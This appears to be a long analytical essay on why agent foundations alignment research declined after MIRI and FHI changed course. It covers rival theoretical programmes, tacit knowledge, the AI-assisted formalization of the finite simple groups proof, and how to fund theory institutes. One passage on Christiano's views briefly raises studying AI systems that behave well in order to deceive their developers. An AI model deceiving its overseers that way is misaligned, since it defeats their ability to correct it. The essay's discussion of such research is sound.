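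Much of that agreement came from a trend across the whole model, so it reveals less about what each component does. The 0.51 came from plain curvature, a measure researchers used long before anyone applied singular learning theory to language models. A count closer to λ picked out individual components but didn't track the growth of those already in the bracket circuit. Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the standard way of estimating λ moves each parameter by several times its own size, which changes the predictions it is supposed to preserve.

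*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that real networks have too many parameters, and too little data for their size, for the theory's exact results to apply well. On this view the experiments are valuable, but they support a looser analogy with thermodynamics rather than singular learning theory itself.

Computational mechanics has produced a cleaner match between theory and network, though in simpler settings. Its central idea is that a predictor can treat two histories as the same if they imply the same probabilities for what follows. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, and tosses it repeatedly. The sequences HHT, HTH and THH all make it 70% likely that the first coin is in use. A perfect predictor can therefore ignore the order of the tosses and track only the number of heads minus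 the number of tails.

With more complicated sources, the set of possible beliefs can form a fractal, which theorists can calculate before looking inside any network. Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from such a source. In 2024 they were the first to show that its internal activity contained the same fractal, according to the literature review in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026).

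*Beliefs in feedback* extends this research to interacting agents and examines whether a network represents the agents separately. Separate beliefs can save a lot of space. A full table of probabilities for ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,023 numbers, but if the facts are independent, ten numbers are enough.

The theory is less informative about unfamiliar situations, where alignment researchers most need help. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that computational mechanics identifies what a network should keep track of, but doesn't predict how the network will handle sequences that were missing from its training, so the researchers based their prediction on the design of transformers instead.

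Natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, are a mathematical version of natural abstractions. A quantity Λ is a natural latent for two sets of observations if someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one set from seeing the other, and if either set alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, if two people each watch a separate long series of tosses of the same bent coin, the coin's bias very nearly meets both conditions. Two minds that organise their observations around such quantities should be able to translate each other's concepts.

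It is less clear that advanced AI systems will use these abstractions. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader thought the mathematics could well be correct but gave an "extremely low probability" to an advanced system relying on the abstractions so heavily that developers could find its goal and replace it. Another reader was more hopeful, citing an experiment in which different networks represented even unfamiliar data in similar ways.

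ARC's heuristic arguments estimate the risk of rare failures by assuming that events are independent, then revising the estimate when someone finds a reason they are not. Suppose a system causes harm only if two safeguards fail, and each fails on one input in 10,000. The first estimate is one harmful input in 100 million. If an analysis of the network shows that the same inputs defeat both safeguards, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. ARC wants such estimates for trained networks, so the complaint that theorists ignore deep learning doesn't apply to its work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* questions whether this much mathematics can ever keep up with what developers discover by trial and error.

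### What did a decade of work produce?

Agent foundations researchers have proved theorems and clarified problems, but they have not produced methods that developers use to make AI systems safer. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) describes the field's goal as so distant that none of its progress makes people feel closer to it.

Opinions inside MIRI differ by programme. The employee who defended Yudkowsky also said, as a personal view, that a 2020 and 2021 research push, in which many people worked on a speculative idea, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The same employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. That is a real achievement, but it will not satisfy a sceptic who wants tools.

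Vanessa Kosoy's programme has continued to produce results that build on earlier ones. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alex Appel and Kosoy study an agent's "regret", which is how much worse it does than the best available strategy would have done. An agent is learning well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If regret grows with the square root of that number, for example, 100 times as many decisions lead to only 10 times as much total regret, so the average per decision falls to a tenth.

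The best general theory of this kind assumed that the truth was among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extended it to infra-Bayesian agents, which can't rely on that assumption, though with looser regret bounds. Their algorithm forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them. Scott Garrabrant's team had defined logical inductors nine years earlier for reasoning about mathematics, and the definition proved useful in a theory of learning and action.

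Kosoy hopes for a more direct connection with current AI. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a theory of how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts. The theory might explain why deep learning works as well as it does on new data, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees. Abram Demski has similar hopes for condensation, but neither researcher has yet shown that developers can use these theories.

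Practical tools may also be the wrong thing to ask for at this stage. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair compares the field to computability theory, which studies what any step-by-step procedure could calculate. Alan Turing and others defined this in the 1930s, before there were electronic computers. Nobody can prove the definition right, because the everyday idea of a procedure is not mathematical. People trust it because several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent. But that agreement came within a few years, and agent foundations has no comparable agreement about what an agent is.

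Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that society had spent very little on alignment and that nobody yet knew how hard it was. If the rough headcounts are right and agent foundations averaged about 12 full-time researchers between 2013 and 2024, it received some 130 person-years of work. A large physics experiment can use more than that in a few months. The lack of tools is therefore weak evidence that the problems are unsolvable, but better evidence that such a small group won't solve them quickly.

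### Was there enough time?

Shorter timelines make slow research less attractive even if nothing else about it changes. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and research is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. If the median estimate puts AGI m years away, a project that takes T years has a 0.5^(T/m) chance of finishing in time.

| Median time until AGI | Chance that a 3-year project finishes first | Chance that a 10-year project finishes first |
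|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 89% | 68% |
| 9 years | 79% | 46% |
| 3 years | 50% | 10% |

With 18 years left, the slow project has to be 1.3 times as valuable as the quick one to be the better choice. That rises to 1.7 times with 9 years left, the median estimate in MIRI's 2023 poll, and to five times with 3 years left. Shorter timelines could therefore make MIRI's leaders lose interest in a theory even if they found nothing wrong with it.

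The calculation assumes that unfinished research is worthless, which favours the quick project. It also doesn't account for whether the quick project would solve the problem. Wentworth made this point about interpretability in the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, saying its researchers were plausibly on course to handle the core problems of alignment, but only if they had about ten times as long as they seemed to have. If that is right, the deadline rules out the most popular empirical approach as well as long-horizon conceptual work, and gives researchers little reason to prefer one over the other. MIRI's leaders came to a similar conclusion and turned to policy.

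Researchers who expected today's methods to be nearly good enough had a much stronger reason to switch, because they thought that a few years of experiments could make a real difference and that they didn't need a complete theory of agency.

### Experiments on language models

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky confuses two claims. Christiano agrees that people have to align the first dangerously powerful system on the first attempt, but he doesn't think it follows that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet interpretability standards that they currently miss. They can also study how a system might behave well to deceive its developers.

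Shah made a related argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He said that if AI improves gradually, systems will probably have less severe failures before they can cause human extinction, and developers will have time to correct them. Shah expected people to learn from these failures, but recognised that others expected developers to patch the visible fault and release the system again.

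Theorists object that researchers can't use experiments to learn about the systems that matter most. A reader replying to *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that experimenting on one that did would probably be no use. If so, people would need a theory to know what to expect beyond the systems they can test.

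But a theory that nobody can test may be wrong without anyone noticing. Proofs can expose errors in the steps of an argument, but they can't show that the argument is about the right thing. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader saw the lack of reliable feedback as a core difficulty for agent foundations, and quoted the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy on how badly people reason in long abstract chains without regularly checking them against reality.

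Christiano's position lies between the two. He expects experiments to teach researchers a lot, but warns that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, and so won't have to solve it. Nor will experience show researchers which of their small models resemble the real danger. Researchers therefore still need conceptual arguments that a result about today's models will carry over to later ones.

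Language models explain little of MIRI's decision in 2020, because experiments on them were only beginning to be useful for alignment. They do help explain what happened afterwards, because a newcomer in 2023 could train or question a capable model within days and learn something from the result. Agent foundations offered no comparably quick way to learn something.

### The pull of AI companies

AI companies can offer alignment researchers far more money than a small nonprofit can, along with access to the most capable models and hundreds of colleagues. Kosoy's group, by comparison, spent about $400,000 in a year, raised from five sources. A request on the crowdfunding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. The companies' computing power is mainly useful for experiments, so it attracts theorists only if they are willing to change their research.

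Companies may also affect which ideas about alignment spread. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines the head of a company who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One expert thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while another has views that one could stretch to permit racing in some circumstances. The company adopts the second expert's views, and the version that spreads among its staff is friendlier to racing than the original.

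Wentworth gives no documentary evidence for this explanation. One reviewer who rejected most of the essay still agreed that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* places most company safety researchers on Christiano's side of the debate. That fits Wentworth's explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that people who already believe in experiments on current models go to work at the companies that have those models.

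Recruitment by companies does not explain the largest losses well. MIRI's leaders left research to campaign against what the companies were doing. Some prominent researchers have left companies to do research elsewhere, including Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment team before working on theory at ARC, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to help start RESI. Nobody seems to have counted how many theorists joined companies. Recruitment may have a larger effect on students choosing a first job, since for most of them theory would mean less pay and an uncertain grant.

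### Promise or fashion?

People may leave a field because they have learned something that makes the work seem less likely to succeed. They may also leave because it is going out of fashion, as others leave or other work becomes easier to get credit for. These departures look much the same from outside, so the best evidence of why people left is what they knew and what they stood to gain at the time.

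MIRI's leaders seem to have lost faith in the work itself. They knew it better than anyone, had the money to continue, and left for an unpopular cause. They said at the time that progress was too slow for the years remaining, but did not claim to have found a fatal flaw. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* notes that nobody else has proved the task impossible or very unlikely to succeed either. Researchers "simply fail, and abandon the task".

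Other people may have read too much into MIRI's decision. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, a theorist MIRI had once paid wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The theorist thought MIRI had made important progress but had engaged too little with earlier research and been badly organised, faults another group could avoid. Christiano, who disagreed with MIRI about much else, similarly said that its failure to find a formula for corrigibility was "not much evidence" that the idea was unworkable, because MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

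Wentworth describes how a field can turn away from hard problems without anyone learning that they are hopeless. One newcomer spends a few months on a hard problem, concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to policy. Another picks an easier problem, gets modest results, and stays. Suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year half of those on the hard one leave, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After three years, about 13 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share of researchers has fallen from 50% to 15%.

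Christiano agrees that people drift towards whatever research is most tractable. But they would do the same if the hard problem were hopeless, and Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones. The reviewer who disliked the essay thought much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on.

Popularity has been a poor guide in AI before. The AI researcher Leo Gao pointed out in the same discussion that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and that a paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed at first. Language specialists had objected that neural networks only imitated the surface of understanding. Gao argued that critics of empirical alignment research may be making the same mistake. These examples could equally encourage a theorist whose work is out of favour, since they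 show only that a field can be badly wrong about an idea.

The money that arrived in 2026 suggests that researchers and funders had not simply lost interest in theory, since they would then have had little reason to start Resolution and RESI or to give Resolution $160 million. Most of the new money supports theory about how networks learn or about guarantees that don't depend on how a system thinks, and very little has gone to agent foundations. This suggests that they doubt a theory of ideal agents will apply to real systems soon enough to matter. Their agreement doesn't show that the doubt is correct, because they did not reach it independently: they had read the same arguments and watched MIRI give up.

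## What is lost when a research group disbands?

When a research group disbands, its publications survive, and its members may continue elsewhere but lose the daily contact through which they shared unwritten knowledge. With the closures at MIRI and FHI, the field certainly lost experienced staff and places to train newcomers. It probably also lost knowledge of what had failed and judgement about what to try next, though nobody has measured this.

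### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that people pass on by working together. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in *The TEA Set* (1974), which follows British physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. They had the published descriptions, but the only ones who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Talking to somebody who understood the laser but had never built one did not help, and some groups failed even with good contacts. One electrical lead, for example, had to be short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without knowing that it mattered, so they could not have put it in a paper.

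In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi report something similar among nuclear weapons designers. Theory and computer models could not fully predict whether a new weapon would work, so designers relied on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, a country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them. Soviet scientists, for example, needed about four years to explode a copy of the first American plutonium bomb, even though spies had obtained a detailed description of it. They also had to find uranium and build reactors, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Their eventual success suggests that lost tacit knowledge is difficult to replace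 but can be recovered.

Conceptual alignment research, like mathematics, has no equipment for another group to copy. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that even mathematical knowledge exists mainly in a community of people and only secondarily in its documents, although a reader can check a proof without meeting its author. Mathematicians explain an idea face to face with gestures, sketches and loose comparisons, but on paper they turn it into formal steps, and readers have to work out the idea again for themselves.

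Thurston had seen the consequences in his early field, the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved a series of major theorems in the 1970s and wrote them up for specialists. Within a few years most people had left the field, partly because they thought he was finishing the subject and partly because his papers gave newcomers little help in learning how he thought. When he moved to another area of geometry, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and a larger community grew up around it.

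### What happens after scientists leave

Economists have used sudden deaths and political dismissals to measure what researchers contribute to the people around them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) covers 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career, and compares their co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas as well as a helpful colleague.

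Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares German and Austrian science departments that lost different shares of their staff when the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them because they were Jewish. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output was still lower decades later. Allied bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss didn't last. Losing eminent scientists did the most harm because they had attracted other good ones.

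Yet in an earlier study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no measurable fall in the output of the colleagues who stayed, even when they had lost people in their own specialty. Students suffered much more. His *Quality Matters* (2010) estimates that when the quality of a mathematics department's professors fell by one standard deviation, a doctoral student's chance of publishing the thesis in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10.

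*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, reported a more encouraging result from the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Former collaborators published less in those subfields after the death, but other scientists published about 8% more and made up the whole loss within roughly five years. Many of them had never worked on the subject before, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders were less likely to enter subfields where the dead scientist's circle was close-knit or still controlled funding and journals.

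These results point in different directions because they follow different people. Collaborators and students can lose a great deal while the field gains from newcomers with other ideas. Whether the field gains overall depends on how many outsiders there are. Suppose two fields each produce 100 papers a year, and after a leader's death the collaborators' output falls by 7% while everyone else's rises by 8%:

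- 20 papers from collaborators and 80 from others become 18.6 + 86.4 = 105
- 90 papers from collaborators and 10 from others become 83.7 + 10.8 = 94.5

Agent foundations resembles the field with few outsiders, since it has only about ten full-time researchers. MIRI's decision also removed the jobs, whereas a biologist's death usually leaves posts and grants that others can compete for. But MIRI's theorists are alive and at least two have continued the same research, so less has been lost than if they had died. The cryptographers and learning theorists behind the organisations founded in 2026 look like the outsiders in Azoulay's study, but new money and rapid progress in AI explain their arrival at least as well as MIRI's departure does, and most of them work on neighbouring questions.

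### What MIRI and FHI left behind

Much of the two institutes' work is still available to anyone who wants to continue it.

| Kind of knowledge | What survives in writing | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed approaches | MIRI's general explanation of why it gave up its 2017 programme | Which ideas it tried and where each one broke down |
| Judgement about definitions | Finished frameworks, such as logical induction | Why researchers preferred them to the alternatives |
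| Unpublished results | Hints and announcements | The results themselves, and their proofs |
| Shared vocabulary | Established terms, such as "corrigibility" | Half-formed ideas that colleagues could refer to in a word |
| Training of newcomers | Papers, talks and research agendas | Regular contact with several experienced people at once |

The best-documented loss at MIRI is access to its private research. In 2020 MIRI called its public work "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so outsiders can't judge the rest from what they have read. Knowledge from the 2017 programme may survive in MIRI's notes or in the memories of the people who worked on it, but a newcomer can't look it up.

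A newcomer who doesn't know what failed could spend years repeating it. Suppose there are ten plausible definitions of some concept, one of them is right, and testing each takes a year. Finding the right one by trying them in random order takes 5.5 years on average. If an earlier group has already ruled out eight and published its reasons, the average falls to 1.5 years. This depends on the earlier group having been correct. If it wrongly rejected the right definition, only a newcomer who hasn't seen its list or doesn't trust it could find the answer. This may partly explain why outsiders do so well after an eminent scientist dies.

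Announcing a result without publishing the details can be worse than keeping it secret. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes finding what he considers his best theorem while preparing his last invited conference talk. He had already left academia to start a company, so he mentioned the result informally on his final slide and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but later realised that claiming the theorem had removed the incentive. Nate Soares's promise of a paper on tiling agents may have had the same effect, since a young theorist would gain little credit for rediscovering his solution.

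Some evidence suggests that judgement about definitions stays in people's heads after the theorems are public. Four years after logical induction appeared, Abram Demski published an essay that he admitted could be seen as "merely an explanation" of the older result, though he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. This understanding survived because Demski was still paid to think about the subject and chose to write it down. Nobody knows how many similar insights he and his colleagues never wrote up.

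Working side by side also seems to have helped MIRI's researchers recognise dead ends. During the pandemic many of them lived and worked together in rural areas, and MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often. The biggest change was giving up the 2017 programme. MIRI based this report on impressions rather than measurements, but an independent theorist with no nearby colleagues could easily spend longer on a bad idea.

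At FHI, the clearest losses were people and training. Sandberg writes that the institute eventually lost its lead researchers and a "promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers" because of the hiring freeze. FHI had started its Research Scholars Programme because job applicants often seemed too focused on narrow topics and uninterested in connecting their work to anyone else's. The institute's closure therefore removed one of the few places that trained people to work across disciplines. Sandberg also calls the seminar room whiteboards the institute's "shared brains", and says he often failed to reach his office because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way. Those conversations plausibly produced ideas that never appeared in a paper.

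However, some of FHI's way of working has outlived it. One member told Sandberg that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, but thought this culture had since spread to wider networks. FHI's 2008 report on copying a human brain into a computer also shows how a written plan can help a small field survive. The report grew out of a 2007 workshop, and in 2023 many of the original participants met again in Oxford, with newcomers, to review the progress since then. FHI was still open in 2023, so the meeting doesn't show that the field could have survived without the institute.

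### The theorem that four people understood

Mathematicians have long worried about losing the proof of one of their largest theorems, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube that leave it looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in some 15,000 pages across 500 articles.

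Even at its height, the project depended on personal contact. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, describes specialists learning about important proofs at meetings long before publication. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan that divided the remaining work into cases, and then kept track of who was doing what. Remmert and Waldecker argue that such a project needs at least one person with an overview of the whole, though they don't think the proof would have been impossible without Gorenstein.

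In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but it still had a large gap. Mathematicians had only partly solved one difficult case and never published the work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. They knew exactly what they had to prove, but the unpublished partial solution still left them a great deal to do.

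By 2015 perhaps only four people understood the whole proof, and Scientific American gave their ages as 66, 67, 70 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told the magazine. Two of the four, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, had been working since 1982 on a shorter, better organised version that they began with Gorenstein, and had published just over half of it. They found it hard to recruit younger mathematicians, who considered the theorem finished and wanted to do something new.

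### What AI agents recovered

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math ended the fear that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be lost when its experts died. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. An earlier team of 15 people took six years to formalize just one of the theorems on which the classification depends.

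This work recovers one kind of tacit knowledge. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a separate project to translate parts of the same proof. Its researchers found that mathematicians often left out conditions, or assumed that readers would know when two definitions were equivalent. Experts fill these gaps without noticing, but every one must be spelled out for a computer. Once the agents have done this, later readers no longer depend on an expert to fill them in.

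Axiom also found 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies groups with a particular mismatch between the whole group and its parts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof relied on a false claim. The agents found counterexamples to that claim, so Axiom had to prove the theorem differently.

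虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Axiom asked Lyons and Solomon for help. They suggested a new route based on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976, and the AI system then proved the missing result. If this account is right, the route came from two of the four people whose deaths mathematicians had feared. The project did not test whether the AI system would have failed without them.

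MIRI's unwritten knowledge would be much harder to recover. The agents working on the classification knew the exact statement they had to prove and had most of the argument in print. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, also shows the plan that Axiom gave the agents at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books and set 108 milestones. Agent foundations has no final theorem to prove, because its researchers are still trying to decide on the right definitions. Agents could translate the logical induction paper into Lean and check every proof in it, but they couldn't learn from it which definitions MIRI had rejected, or why.

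Researchers can preserve more of this if they record it as they go. According to 韩, FormaTheoria logs failed paths so that its agents don't repeat them. For older work, somebody has to ask the people who did it. Remmert and Waldecker are interviewing contributors to the classification and collecting their letters, because the published proofs don't explain how Gorenstein and others divided the work. Sandberg's final report and Ough's interviews have done some of this for FHI. MIRI's 2017 programme seems to have no comparable history, although the people who worked on it could still write one.

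## Could endowed institutes for pure theory house the work?

An endowed institute could employ ten or twenty theorists indefinitely, and philanthropists now have enough money to create one. But an endowment would probably not have prevented the losses at MIRI or FHI, because neither ran out of money. Endowments also pay out slowly, so a funder who expects superintelligence within about 15 years could pay for more research before then by spending the capital itself.

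### How three theory institutes work

The best-known model is the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, New Jersey. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had just sold their department store, founded it in 1930 with $5 million (roughly $100 million today). Its first director, Abraham Flexner, wanted scholars to have complete intellectual liberty and no administrative duties. According to the IAS's *Mission & History*, one of its two founding principles was to pursue knowledge "with no view to its immediate utility".

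The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) has no formal links to a university. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance, it has 28 permanent faculty, who select about 200 visiting researchers a year. Its trustees decide each year what share of the endowment to spend. The institute's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025) put the endowment at $1.26 billion and the year's actual spending rate at 5.12%. That spending covered about two thirds of operating costs. The endowment still grew, because its investments returned about 7% and donors added $46 million.

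The Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Ontario, specialises in theoretical physics. Mike Lazaridis, co-founder of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, started it in 1999 and has given it more than C$150 million. It had C$469 million in investments in March 2025, but it still depends on governments renewing their grants. Its *Summarized Financial Statements* (2025) show that government grants covered 47% of its spending in the year to July 2024. The federal government has promised C$34 million over five years and Ontario C$36 million over three, according to its *Summary of Operating Costs*, and the Ontario agreement ends in 2027.

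Perimeter also sets itself yearly targets. Perimeter Institute's *2025 annual report* (2025) reports 450 projects and publications, and says the institute missed its target for papers with at least 500 citations because the reporting year was shortened. An endowment therefore doesn't stop an institute from counting papers, though a large institute can meet such targets without asking every researcher for results every year.

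The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico has studied complex systems since 1984 without a large endowment. It averages 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows and more than 100 external faculty, according to *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute*, from appliedeconjobs. The external faculty have their main posts elsewhere, so the institute doesn't have to pay their full salaries. Resident faculty do no formal teaching, but their posts last five years at a time, and the institute asks them to help develop proposals, according to its advertisement *SFI resident faculty search*.

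The Santa Fe Institute's income varies widely from year to year. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show contributions of $53.9 million in 2021, $7.5 million in 2023 and $47.3 million in 2024. Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* reports that when markets fell in 2008, the institute cut back because it expected donations to shrink. It has still lasted more than 40 years, so a theory institute can survive without permanent capital if it has enough committed donors.

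| | IAS | Perimeter | Santa Fe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested capital or net assets | $1,263M | C$469M | $84M |
| Yearly spending | $92.7M | C$36.0M | $17.0M |
| Share of spending that 4% of the capital would cover | 55% | 52% | 20% |

### Does permanent freedom produce ideas?

The physicist Richard Feynman thought the IAS model harmed research. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls watching its scholars while at Princeton in the 1940s. They had no classes to teach and no other obligations, so when their ideas stopped coming they felt guilty and had nothing else to do. Feynman blamed "not enough real activity and challenge", since the scholars had no contact with experimenters and no students asking questions. He wrote that teaching gave him something useful to do when he was stuck, and that he would never accept a post without it.

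Feynman was giving his impression of a few people, and researchers at IAS did produce some important conceptual work. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper there in 1935 arguing that quantum mechanics was incomplete. After an initial debate, most physicists ignored the question for decades, but the paper led John Bell to his theorem in 1964 and later became a foundation of quantum information theory. Einstein also spent much of his time at IAS looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, which he never found. A permanent post allowed him to work on both, and nobody could have known in 1935 which would matter more.

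The institute's prizes are weaker evidence than they look. Its past and present researchers include 46 of the 64 people who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, by 2022. Most spent only a limited time there, and the institute picks people who are already promising, so many would probably have won anyway.

Winning the Fields Medal gives mathematicians something close to permanent freedom. *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compared medallists with similarly accomplished mathematicians who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the winners published less, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. Mathematicians' output also tends to fall after tenure. A funder who wants people to leave safe problems might accept fewer papers, but these studies can't show whether the exploration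 was worth the loss.

The success of the Howard Hughes biologists supports long renewable terms, like those at Santa Fe, more than it supports permanent posts without duties, because the biologists ran laboratories full of students and faced regular reviews.

Feynman's objection applies especially to agent foundations, which has few students and almost no experiments. An institute could help with both. Perimeter trains about 25 master's students a year with the University of Waterloo, as well as doctoral students. An alignment institute could also hire a few people to test theories on existing AI models, which researchers in singular learning theory already do. It would be harder to provide experiments for someone still trying to define an agent.

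### What would $160 million buy?

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution could reach $160 million, so a single gift of that size is realistic. Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including a share of offices and administration. The money could support two very different institutes:

- **Endowment:** spending 4% of the capital provides $6.4 million a year, enough for about 21 researchers indefinitely.
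- **Spend-down grant:** 100 researchers cost $30 million a year, so the money lasts about five years.

The $300,000 is a reasonable guess, if slightly low. Santa Fe paid the professors named in its 2024 tax filing between $188,000 and $292,000 before benefits. IAS's operating costs are about $400,000 for each permanent or visiting researcher, though that figure includes housing and dining. The endowment would support 53 people at the $120,000 AFFINE budgeted for each theorist. Endowing ten agent foundations researchers, about as many as the field has now, would take $30 million to $75 million.

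But alignment theory is useful only for a limited period. It might end when somebody builds a superintelligent system, or when AI systems can do the research better than people. Suppose the period ends at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance that it lasts at least t years is e^(−λt). An endowment that spends a fraction d of its initial value each year will, on average, spend this fraction of that value in time:

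d ÷ λ

For a grant that a group spends evenly over T years, the fraction is

(1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

If the period ends at a rate of 10% a year, the endowment would spend on average 0.04 ÷ 0.1, or 40%, of its initial value before then. A five-year grant would spend 79% on average. The endowment would still have its capital afterwards, but too late to pay for useful theory.

| Rate at which the period ends | Median time left | Endowment: expected spending in time | Five-year grant: expected spending in time |
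|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 200% | 95% |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 80% | 88% |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 40% | 79% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 20% | 63% |

The endowment can spend more than 100% of the original sum because it earns investment returns for decades. On these assumptions, it beats the five-year grant only if the period has less than a 20% chance of ending within five years, which means a median of more than about 15 years. If MIRI researchers' 2023 median estimate of nine years was right, expected spending before the period ends would be 52% for the endowment and 83% for the grant. Returns on the grant's unspent money would raise its figure slightly.

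However, the calculation counts every year of work as equally useful, which is doubtful for long-horizon research. A theorist can't finish a ten-year question on a five-year grant, however many colleagues the grant supports. Spending $160 million over ten years would support 53 people, and at a 10% rate, an expected 63% of the money would be used in time. But the chance that the period lasts all ten years is only 37%. A funder therefore has to decide whether many shorter attempts are worth more than a few long ones that may not finish.

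Pure theory can take decades to become useful, as Flexner's own example shows. In a 1939 essay, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, he argued that Einstein's theory of relativity would have been impossible without non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians had developed with no practical use in mind. Einstein finished his theory more than 80 years after the first publications on that geometry. An endowment could fund research for that long, but alignment researchers probably need results sooner.

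Trustees of an alignment institute could start with an endowment and spend the capital faster if timelines became shorter, but only if they had chosen investments they could sell quickly and found donors who allowed them to spend their gifts. At IAS, by contrast, nearly half of the investments were subject to lock-up agreements in June 2025, about $98 million of them until 2031 or later. Donors had also required the institute to preserve $406 million permanently.

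### What an endowment does and doesn't protect

An endowment mainly spares researchers from renewing grants, but Perimeter's reliance on two governments shows that this works only if the capital is large relative to the staff. An institute that grows until its endowment covers only half its budget has to raise money again.

MIRI's theorists instead needed protection from their leaders' loss of hope in the research. Spending 4% a year of MIRI's expected 2024 reserve of $16 million would have paid five theorists indefinitely at AFFINE's rate, but MIRI's leaders preferred to use the money for other work. The same leaders would probably have used a larger reserve for other work too.

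Donors can guard against this by restricting their gifts. Almost two thirds of IAS's endowment carries some restriction, and the Perimeter Institute lists a $5 million gift for a chair in theoretical physics. A chair in agent foundations that cost $300,000 a year would need an endowment of about $7.5 million. If MIRI had held such gifts, its leaders could not simply have moved the money to policy. But the restriction would have applied even if they were right that the research was too slow, and the money would have stayed in a field that its best-informed supporters no longer believed in.

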